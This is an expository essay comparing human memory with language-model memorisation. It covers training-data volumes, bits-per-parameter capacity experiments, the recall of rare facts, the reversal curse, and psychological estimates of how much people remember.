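2 million bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 115 trillion bytes

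This is about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text. LeCun concludes that text alone is too poor a source for human-level intelligence. An earlier version of his estimate assumed ten bytes per fibre, which gave the child far more data than any language model.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English carries roughly one bit per character. At this rate, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours come to 72 million bytes, about 1/1,600,000 of LeCun's figure.

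The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. LeCun counts the raw signal in the optic nerve. If a child stares at a sleeping dog for a minute, the fibres keep firing, even though almost everything they transmit was predictable from the second before. Zheng and Meister count the bits needed to specify what a person does, out of everything the person might have done, so their count leaves out the dog's colour unless it affects what the child does.

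The information content of text is much smaller than its raw size. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, but they would compress to 4.5 terabytes at the 0.6 bits per byte that Greene measured for recent news. At the same rate of compression, a person reading 240 words a minute takes in about 24 characters, or 14 bits, a second, which is close to Zheng and Meister's figure for human behaviour.

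It is therefore misleading to treat LeCun's 115 terabytes as equivalent to a text corpus of similar size. Video compresses much further than text, and nobody knows how much of the remaining information a child learns from. Children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently, so visual input cannot be essential for language, though it may help children learn about the physical world. The figure of 10 bits per second is no better a measure of a child's experience, because people can learn from things they never act on. Neither number includes what evolution has built into the brain before birth. Saldaña Ulloa seems right to treat any comparison of human words with model tokens as accurate only to within an order of magnitude, partly because children learn through several senses and through interaction.

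### Quantity and breadth

Two learners can process the same number of words but meet very different amounts of variety. The K2 Team's web collection contains 7.75 billion documents averaging about 650 words each. Our lifelong reader could finish about a million of that length. The collection includes court opinions, patents, medical abstracts, philosophy papers, European parliamentary debates and chat logs of people asking for help with their computers. Few people regularly read more than two or three of these genres.

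The difference in the number of languages is even larger. Apertus's training text covers 1,811 languages, while hardly anyone reads more than a handful. But the amount of text in each language isn't proportional to its number of speakers, because it depends on what developers can find and what they want. The K2 Team collected 753 billion tokens of French and only 78 billion of Chinese. Its Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino text totals 17 billion tokens. Even if a token in these languages is only a third of a word, that is an average of more than two lifetimes of reading per language.

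One child's language, by contrast, is narrow enough for a small model to distinguish the household from others. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, used transcripts from cameras that young children wore at home. For each of 16 children, they trained small models on 100,000 words from that child's surroundings, then tested them on new speech from all 16 homes. The models needed on average 0.77 fewer bits per word for speech from the home they were trained on, and the advantage held for every child. In recordings made six to twelve months later, the advantage was still about 0.46 bits.

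Almost 95 per cent of the advantage came from words missing from a model's training sample, although these made up only about 6 per cent of the words in the test. They included names, household terms and some transcription errors. A model trained on language from one home, for example, will do badly on the names of the pets next door. Models trained on different homes differed much less in how well they learned grammar, so a narrow sample is not necessarily poor for every purpose.

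A child's language is also interactive. As Mayer Martins and colleagues point out, caregivers respond to what children say, repeat it and correct it. If a toddler points at a cat and says "dog", somebody will probably say "No, that's a cat". In pretraining, the text is the same whatever the model predicts, and the only correction is the next token. A word of conversation may therefore teach a learner more than a word of web text, and a ratio of word counts doesn't capture that difference.

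How much a model gains from broad training data seems to depend on its size. The K2 Team compared a mix of data rich in web text with one that had more instructions and worked solutions. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the second mix averaged 40.5 across 13 tests and the web-heavy mix averaged 36.6. For a model about twenty times as large, the team projected the opposite order, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the other. The team suggests that small models benefit quickly from concentrated lessons, while larger ones have room to make use of the web's variety. It acted on the projection without training large models on both mixes to test it.

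*K2-Horizon* also describes a large dataset that lacked variety in one respect. The team generated 2.3 million records of a model working on programming tasks, totalling 70 billion tokens, or more than 80 lifetimes of reading. They had carefully varied the tasks, but in every record the project was in a folder called "/workspace". The model they trained on these records kept looking for "/workspace" when the project was somewhere else. On tasks that didn't name the folder, it used twice as many commands and its success rate fell by 40 per cent.

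## Controlled experiments: how much a model can store and how it learns a fact

To measure how much information a model retains from its training data, researchers train models on made-up material, such as random strings or the birthdays of invented people. They know exactly how many bits this material contains and how often the model processed it, and the model cannot have learned it anywhere else. These experiments have given rough estimates of a model's capacity, the most information about its training data that it can hold.

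### Random strings and 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues want to count only memorised bits, so they have to subtract what a reader could predict from knowing the process that generated the text. They can only estimate this for real text, but random strings avoid the problem. If every token is drawn independently from a fixed list, even a perfect reader can only guess, and learning one string doesn't help predict the next. Generalisation is impossible, so every bit the trained model saves in encoding the strings must come from memorisation.

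Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with strings of 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a string takes 704. If a trained model can encode a string in only 100 bits, it has memorised the other 604. As a check, they also tested 1,024 strings that were not in the training data, and the models shortened the encoding of each by less than a quarter of a bit.

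To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of random strings. The total number of memorised bits rose until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This ceiling was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Across the study, the team trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. *How much can language models memorize?*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, gives the same estimate.

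Doubling the space for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or about 9 per cent. Most of a model's file size therefore cannot be used to store training text, at least with current training methods.

On real text, the models also memorised more as the datasets grew, until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less and began to generalise. A plausible reason is that a model short of space saves more bits by storing a general rule of English, which helps a little in millions of sentences, than by storing the exact wording of one sentence, which helps only there.

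A model can generalise before its capacity is full, however. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on division in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit. Some models learned the general method straight away, even though they had more than enough capacity to store every training answer. Larger models memorised the answers first and succeeded on new problems only later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye's explanation is that larger models memorise a given dataset much faster, so beyond a certain size they memorise the answers before they learn the method.

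### Why experiments give different constants

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies instead of random strings. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, which the researchers chose at random and wrote up in varied English sentences. A random birthday within one century takes about 15 bits, so they could calculate how much information a set of biographies contained. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, their models held about 2 bits per parameter. This figure covers knowledge that a model can use, for example to answer a question about somebody's birthday, whether or not it can recite the biography.

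Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts without a mistake. They tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies had and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. With every parameter included, the larger datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, which agrees well with Allen-Zhu and Li. Their main result was that the width of the model needed to grow only slowly as the number of facts rose from 45 to almost 50,000. This seems to break the proportional rule, but width does not count the row of parameters that each new entity got along with its own token. In the largest experiment these rows made up 99 per cent of the model.

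Two other studies from 2026 found lower values. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.83 when they fitted the line slightly differently. For this measurement, they used models with only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. During training, they randomly switched off parts of the model and steadily shrank its parameters, both of which discourage memorisation. They also counted only memorisation of the answer in each example, not of the four tokens before it. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter using strings of 100 random binary digits. They counted a string only once the model predicted 90 per cent of its digits, so partly learned strings below that threshold added nothing to the total.

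Tan and colleagues tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a model whose own parameters stay fixed. On a small model, adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained the whole model. The capacity of adapters of about the same size differed by half depending on which part of the model they modified. Measured capacity was 14 to 34 per cent lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, when it was still rising slightly.

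| Experiment | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings of tokens | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings of tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 (1,000 exposures) or 1 (100 exposures) |
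| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | 0.5 to 1 |

The differences between these estimates are smaller than they look, because each depends on how long the models trained, what counted as stored and which parameters the researchers included. A reasonable range for a large language model after long training on suitable data seems to be 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The same parameters may well be able to hold more than current training methods achieve.

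Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models' parameters to 8 bits each and lost no knowledge, so the models stored 2 bits of knowledge in every 8 bits of space. Rounding to 4 bits cut the amount stored to 0.7 bits per parameter. They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much.

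### Estimating the size of closed models

If facts take up space, a model that knows more obscure facts probably has more parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li of Pine AI, 2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) uses this idea to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep those sizes secret. The test began with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and 1,311 remained after a check for ambiguous names. The hard ones ask for facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as when a little-known bridge opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on.

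Li gave the test to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores. This relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 per cent of the questions correctly, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

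These figures are very rough. Above a trillion parameters, the line is based on only two open models, and the method estimated 490 billion parameters for an open model that has 70 billion. Refusals can also distort the estimates. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored like a model with 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 like one with 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the fact that the newer model more readily says it doesn't know, and treats such estimates as lower limits.

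The comparison of old and new models is more convincing. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have learned to get much more reasoning out of the same number of parameters, but apparently not more obscure facts. This is consistent with facts taking up a fixed amount of space, but it could also be because newer corpora mention these facts no more often than older ones did.

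### A storage budget for 15 trillion tokens

With a figure for capacity, we can estimate how much of its training text a model could possibly retain. Take the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

8 × 10⁹ parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits

On the other side is the detail in the corpus that general knowledge doesn't supply. If a token averages 4 bytes and a good model still needs 0.8 bits per byte, this comes to:

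15 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes × 0.8 bits ≈ 4.8 × 10¹³ bits

So the model could hold at most about 0.06 per cent of the detail. It has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens it processed. Larger models have more storage per token. The table shows the same calculation for the largest Llama 3 and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Unpredicted detail (bits) | Share it could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter | At 2 bits per parameter |
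|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | 32 trillion | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The calculation assumes 0.8 bits per byte. At the 0.6 that Greene measured on recent news, the shares would be a third higher. Duplicated text would raise them further, since a model needs to store a passage only once. The shares would be lower if the calculation reserved some of a model's capacity for grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge of the world, instead of giving all of it to details of particular texts. For the smallest model, even an error by a factor of ten would leave the share below one per cent.

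A model too small to store its whole training corpus still has room for a great deal of text, including any particular book. The first Harry Potter novel has about 77,000 words. At 6 bytes per word and 0.8 bits per byte, its unpredictable detail is about 370,000 bits, which would fit in about 100,000 parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama that can reproduce nearly the whole book would need less than a 600,000th of its capacity to store it. By the same arithmetic, a model with 840 million parameters has room for every word that our two-hour-a-day reader reads in a lifetime.

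Facts also take up much less space than the sentences that express them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have about 20 billion words but contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. Compressed to 0.8 bits per byte, the text itself would take up about 98 billion bits. If their estimate is right, at least six sevenths of the unpredictable detail in these works is wording, and a model can lose all of that wording and still answer questions about the contents.

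### Repetition, variety and forgetting

A model can have room for a fact and still not learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much when trained with 100 exposures per fact as with 1,000, where an exposure is one encounter with the fact in any wording. One pass through a web corpus can include a great many exposures to a well-known fact, such as the capital of the United States, but only one or two to a village mayor's birthday.

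These figures apply to models trained almost to the limit of their capacity. A model with spare capacity needs far fewer repetitions. Tan and colleagues hid 36 eight-digit identification numbers in the examples they used to fine-tune a small model with an adapter. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters, while the identification numbers held 26.4 bits each, or less than a thousand bits in total. After 3 exposures, the adapter retained 4.5 bits of each number, which is equivalent to narrowing down 90 million possible numbers to about 4 million. After 12 exposures it retained 18.9 bits, leaving the equivalent of about 180 possibilities, and after 48 it retained 23.8, leaving about six.

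When the researchers used reinforcement learning on the same material, the adapter stored nothing about the secrets. The model never produced one of the eight-digit numbers by chance, so there was no correct answer to reward. A model can't learn an arbitrary fact through reinforcement learning like this, though it can get better at things it already does some of the time.

Language models memorise faster with practice. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of random binary strings and then replaced it with a fresh set. The models learned the second set much more quickly, even though the strings had nothing in common. Larger models also needed fewer exposures than smaller ones, and the largest model of the simplest type, with 57 million parameters, memorised some 100-digit strings after a single exposure. They found that part of the model had learned to identify which string it was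 processing, a skill that works for any string, so the model only had to store the continuation of each new one. The number of exposures needed to learn a fact therefore depends on the model as well as the fact, and figures from small models probably overstate the number for large ones.

In the same experiment, the models had forgotten the first set by the end of training on the second. The researchers then restored the feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately, to their state before the switch to the second set. They left the attention layers, which carry information between positions, as they were. The hybrid again predicted the first set better than chance, so the feed-forward layers must have held much of what was specific to those strings. Replacing the training data completely is an extreme case. In ordinary pretraining, developers mix their sources, and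 common facts recur.

Varied text helps a model learn facts it can use. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a model invent events and describe them in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other styles. They mixed this material into ordinary web text, at 5 per cent of the total, and tested whether models trained on the mixture could answer questions about the events. The varied documents worked better than plain lists of the facts, which improved the answers least even though they were shorter and so were repeated more often. When the invented material made up 50 per cent or more of the text, the models seemed only to memorise the wording. The team acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the style of the invented world rather than from learning individual facts.

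### What happens to rare facts

A rare fact appears only a few times in a corpus and competes with everything else in it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures per fact, their models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. When the researchers put a special marker in front of every useful document, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, the models learned on their own to prioritise marked text, and the loss shrank to a factor of two. The loss also shrank with more repetition. After 1,000 exposures amid the junk, the models stored only 1.3 times less than after 100 exposures without it.

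Released models' answers to Li's questions show the same pattern. The average recognition rate was 7 per cent for computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations and 59 per cent for those with more than 10,000. But citations explained only about a third of the differences in recognition. A researcher whose name was attached to popular software was often recognised regardless of citations, presumably because tutorials and blog posts repeat the name.

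Fame helps models recall some facts about a subject more than others. For the best-known places, institutions and other subjects on the test, models got names right 73 per cent of the time but founding or opening years only 47 per cent. Almost every text about a famous bridge gives its name, but few mention when it opened. Each fact seems to need enough mentions of its own for a model to learn it.

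Sometimes a model has stored a rare fact but can't produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears and had it continue. The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, passed this test or a closely related one for 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But without extended reasoning, the same models could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25 to 33 per cent of the facts. Storage differed by a few percentage points between popular and obscure subjects, while recall often differed by more than 25.

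The gap depends partly on the definitions, because a model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks but counted as knowing a fact only if it answered all four questions about it. The introductory text may also have helped the model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. In addition, a fact in Wikipedia is less rare than the specialism of a scientist with 40 citations. Together, the two studies suggest that large models mostly fail to store very obscure facts, and that their main difficulty with moderately obscure ones is recall.

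### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure of recall that they named the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The models could complete the description from the name, but when given the description they were no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than any other name. A person who had learned the sentence could probably recall the name from the description.

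The most likely explanation is the direction of training. Because the model learns to predict each next token, the sentence makes the film more probable after the name, but not the reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) compares this with the possibility that models haven't learned how inverse relations, such as parent and child, work. In its controlled experiments, models had learned the relations well enough, and training on both word orders made them almost equally accurate in both directions.

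Researchers can now avoid the problem in several ways. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) does so by adding a special kind of example to the training data. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), models that learn to fill gaps anywhere in a text are also less affected. The same paper cautions that not every sentence has a valid reverse. (All dogs are animals, for instance, but a model that concluded that all animals are dogs would be making a mistake.)

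Even with these remedies, a model may store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training methods that get reversals right. The methods worked only if training at some point required the model to predict the name itself. Inside the models, the two directions looked like separate entries, as if a dictionary had one page for "Barrington, director of" and another for "director, Barrington". A model that needs two entries for one fact also uses its storage inefficiently.

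The reversal curse has weakened in leading models, but Calderon and colleagues found that they still do worse on reversed questions. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. In a multiple-choice test, the models chose the right answer as often for reversed questions as for direct ones. They evidently have some connection from the club to the band, but it isn't strong enough to produce the name when it isn't listed as an option.

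### Why a fact in the prompt is more useful

The reversal curse largely disappears if the sentence is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund's invented celebrities. After fine-tuning, the model matched almost no descriptions to the right names, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce. When the researchers instead put the whole dataset in the prompt, it got nearly every reversal right.

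They found a similar difference with simple logic. One example in the data is "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. Because the words are made up, the model can't have learned the answer in pretraining. After fine-tuning on such pairs of statements, the model drew some correct conclusions, perhaps because a few kinds of syllogism can be solved by associating words. It did much better when the statements were in the prompt instead.

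When a sentence is in the prompt, the model can use all of it while answering, so it can start from either end. Pretraining has also given the model extensive practice at using earlier text to predict what comes next. After fine-tuning on a sentence, the model can use it only through the resulting changes to its parameters, which make one particular continuation more likely but don't include conclusions that nobody wrote down.

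Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger world of 110 categories, copied from real animals and objects but with nonsense names, and there fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can also use the second fact to infer that eagles are birds. Facts learned in pretraining usually appear alongside related ones like this, so the experiments with invented celebrities probably exaggerate how isolated a model's ordinary facts are. The prompt gave little advantage when the model knew only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

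The researchers then used the model's ability to draw inferences from text in its prompt to improve what it learned from fine-tuning. They had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did nearly as well as a model given the documents in its prompt, and in many cases better. This may also help explain why developers now train on so much text written by models. For example, the questions and answers that the K2 Team appends to web pages present the same facts in more ways.

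Extended reasoning may do something similar when a model answers a question. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and the gains were largest for obscure facts and reversed questions. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk can list bands from Manchester and recall where each started. Once it has written "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" in its reasoning, it can use that sentence in either direction.

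## Psychological measurements: how much people remember

Psychologists test what people can recognise, complete or recite, then calculate how much information those people must have retained to do so well. They use this indirect method because they can't train a person from birth on random strings and then measure how much the person remembers.

### Two bits a second

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated that an adult holds about a billion bits of learned information, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information got through. Landauer used his own and other people's experiments, in which participants read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The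 scores of people who had not seen or heard the material showed how much of the participants' scores came from guessing.

In one experiment, people filled in words missing from a passage. Those who had never seen it got 48 per cent right, and those who had read it before got 63 per cent. Landauer took the logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(63/48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word

At the participants' reading speed, that was 1.2 bits a second. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, reports 2.3 bits a second for pictures and between 1 and 3 for several other kinds of material.

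At 2 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person would take in about 3 billion bits in 70 years. Landauer also estimated that people lose a billionth of what they remember every second, or about 3 per cent a year, though he admitted he was uncomfortable with how crude this figure was. After these losses, a person would hold a little over a billion bits at the age of 70.

In a scathing review, Smith accepts Landauer's approach but rejects his use of the logarithm. Suppose that half the words in a text are certain and each of the others could equally be any of 64. A reader will guess about half the words correctly, which Landauer's reasoning converts to 1 bit per word, but the true average is 3 bits. Smith estimates that people gain about 1.5 bits per word from reading and 10 billion bits over a lifetime. These figures are crude too, because he got them by rescaling Landauer's. He recommends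 repeating the experiments with people betting money on the next word, since their stakes would reveal the probabilities they had in mind.

An earlier critic, L. Hunter, opened *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) by calling Landauer's estimate "deeply flawed". Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities". This distinction is important because the experiments on language models measured capacity by adding data until the models could hold no more, which nobody has done with a person.

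Estimates of human capacity usually start from synapses, the connections between brain cells. At a few bits each, the brain's estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses would hold at least ten thousand times Landauer's total. A team at the Salk Institute raised such estimates further by measuring the sizes of synapses in a rat's brain more precisely (Scientific American, *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*). Merkle objects that the brain is highly redundant, so a synapse's existence isn't evidence that it adds to memory. If a brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, as Smith assumes, Landauer's total comes to one bit for every 200,000 of them. Language models have a similar but much smaller gap between capacity and use, since training fills only about 3.6 of the 16 bits each parameter typically takes up.

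### Ten thousand pictures

Landauer also asked how much information people must hold to score as they do on recognition tests. In one such test, reported in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, at 2,000 a day. The students then looked at 160 pairs, each with one old photograph and one new, and picked the old one 83 per cent of the time. Somebody who recognised 66 per cent of the pictures and guessed on the rest would do equally well, so Standing estimated that the students had retained about 6,600.

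As *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out, the two photographs in a pair were usually quite different, so remembering a few words' worth about one could be enough to choose correctly. For example, a student who remembered "a wedding" would not choose a beach. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, made the choice harder. Fourteen people looked at 2,500 objects of different kinds for three seconds each. They chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was a new kind of object, 87.6 per cent when it was another example of the same kind, and 87.2 per cent when it was the same object in a different state or pose.

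Landauer's method converts such a score into bits by assuming that memory gives every picture a random code number, whatever the picture looks like. Viewers make mistakes only when a new picture gets a number already in use. Codes of 13.8 bits allow about 14,000 numbers, and 2,500 pictures occupy about 16 per cent of them. The viewer therefore has to guess for 16 per cent of new pictures. Half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 8 per cent, close to the 7.5 per cent in the experiment. Brady and colleagues added 2 bits for telling apart objects of the same kind and another 2 for their state, which makes 17.8 bits per picture, or 44,500 for the whole set.

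These bits don't describe the remembered images, since the method would give coloured letters and landscapes the same code length if people recognised them equally often. Most of the bits are also inferred. A two-way choice that viewers get right 92.5 per cent of the time conveys only about 0.6 bits, and the method reaches 13.8 by assuming that they would do equally well on every picture.

People recognise far more than they can recall. In another of Standing's experiments, groups of ten saw 200 items, spent 40 minutes writing down what they could remember, and then took a recognition test. They recalled about 52 pictures but recognised 175. For printed words, the figures were about 25 and 135. A recognition test shows people the answer, so they need to remember only one detail that distinguishes it. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes a study in which people recognised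 about 85 per cent of 400 pictures of doors. When the researchers removed the details around the doors, accuracy fell by 20 per cent.

Language models have a similar gap, as Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions.

### What it takes to know a language

Knowledge of a language is easier to list than a lifetime of memories. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how many bits it takes to specify what an adult English speaker knows, out of everything that person might have learned instead. It assumes a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

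| What the speaker knows | Basis of the best guess | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| How words sound | 10 bits per word | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| What words mean | 300 bits per word | 12,000,000 | 554,000 to 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 2 bits per word | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Grammar | Structure of 111 textbook sentences | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
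| Total | | 12.5 million | 0.8 to 41 million |

Over 18 years, 12.5 million bits is about 1,900 bits a day. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, a person would take in that much in 16 minutes.

Word meanings make up 96 per cent of the total and are the least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi treated a meaning as a region in a 300-dimensional space, and learning a word as narrowing down its place by about one bit per dimension. They took the number 300 from a 1997 paper that Landauer co-wrote on a statistical model of word meaning. Their formula also seems to be wrong. Narrowing a bell curve from width R to width r gains log₂(R/r) bits per dimension, but they counted only half of that. Correcting this would raise the best guess to about 24 million bits, still well within their range.

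Their lower limit for meanings uses a different argument, which supposes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with each one. There are 40,000! (40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on) ways to pair them, and picking out the right one takes 554,000 bits. Even this lower limit is more than their best guesses for everything else put together.

The figure for grammar is tiny because it counts only how words group together. "Bill met John" groups as "Bill" and "met John", while "Jill's sister cried" groups as "Jill's sister" and "cried". These are the two possible structures for a three-word sentence, so choosing between them takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible structures, so choosing one takes 14 bits. The estimates leave out tone of voice, the conventions of conversation and which words tend to follow which. They also leave out facts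 about the world that go beyond a word's meaning, such as who invented the accordion.

### Gist and exact wording

People forget the wording of a text much sooner than its meaning. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs had people listen to short passages and then judge whether a test sentence was exactly the same as one they had heard. When tested immediately, they noticed most changes. After another 80 syllables of the passage, or about half a minute, they still noticed changes of meaning but mostly missed changes of form, such as "sent Galileo a letter" for "sent a letter to Galileo".

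Readers may remember some of a text's exact wording for longer than they realise. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, Kuhbandner (2020) asked 41 students to judge the teaching quality of a 3,772-word book chapter, without telling them that a memory test would follow. In the test, they saw two versions of each page, one with a single unimportant word replaced by a synonym, and chose the one they had read. After correction for guessing, they remembered 20.9 per cent of the words immediately after reading and 7.3 per cent a week later.

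The immediate result is solid, but the result after a week is only just distinguishable from chance when all the pages are combined, and not when either half is taken separately. The students were poor judges of their own memory. In the immediate test they said they knew the answer for about a quarter of the pages, but they were right on only 78 per cent of these, where guessing would have given 50 per cent.

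With enough practice, people can learn very long texts by heart. John Seamon and colleagues reported in 2010 on a man known as JB, who started memorising Milton's *Paradise Lost* at 58 while exercising at the gym. He learned the whole poem, more than 10,000 lines, over about nine years, and estimated that it took him 3,000 to 4,000 hours. The poem is about as long as the first Harry Potter novel, so at the same 0.8 bits per byte it contains nearly 400,000 bits of unpredictable detail. JB therefore learned about 0.03 bits a second, a small fraction of the rate at which Landauer's readers picked up information without trying to memorise anything.

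Memorising can be much faster if the material only has to last a short time. Zheng and Meister cite a memory-sport record of 1,467 binary digits learned in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. Some people also have exceptional memories. Kuhbandner mentions Kim Peek, who reportedly read a 656-page Tom Clancy novel in under an hour and a half. Four months later he could name a minor character, give the page that described the character and quote several passages word for word.

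Most people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. *100 Years of Forgetting*, a 1996 review by David Rubin and Amy Wenzel, describes how Hermann Ebbinghaus established this in the 1880s by learning lists of nonsense syllables and timing how long he took to relearn them after delays of up to a month. People remember meaningful material for longer. In a 2015 article for the American teachers' union AFT, the psychologist Daniel Willingham puts the average loss of school learning at about 28 per cent on questions that require an answer from memory, and 16 per cent on multiple-choice tests. He warns that the delays behind these averages varied widely.

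### One person and one model

The table below compares how much an adult remembers with how much a language model stores in its parameters. It uses the two Llama 3 models from the storage budget in the previous section, at 3.6 bits per parameter.

| | One person | A language model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | About 10⁹ bits (Landauer) or 10¹⁰ (Smith) | At most 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits (8 billion parameters) or 1.5 × 10¹² (405 billion) |
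| Retained per word read | 0.4 bits (Landauer) or 1.5 (Smith) | At most 0.003 bits (8 billion parameters) or 0.13 (405 billion) |
| Exact wording | Mostly lost within a minute; a long poem takes years | Nearly a whole book in some cases, little or nothing of most texts |
| Exposures needed | One for most pictures and the gist of a text, many for exact wording | Occasionally one, often dozens, up to 1,000 when the model is nearly full |
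| Forgetting | Fast at first, then slower | None while the parameters stay fixed; severe if training switches to entirely new text |
| Where the information came from | Often remembered, sometimes wrongly | No separate record |

A large model can hold far more than a person but retains less of each word it reads. Readers in Landauer's experiment kept about 150 times as much per word as the smaller Llama could, and three times as much as the larger one could. Part of this difference comes from the smaller model's limited capacity, and part from testing the readers within days, when they would have forgotten more later.

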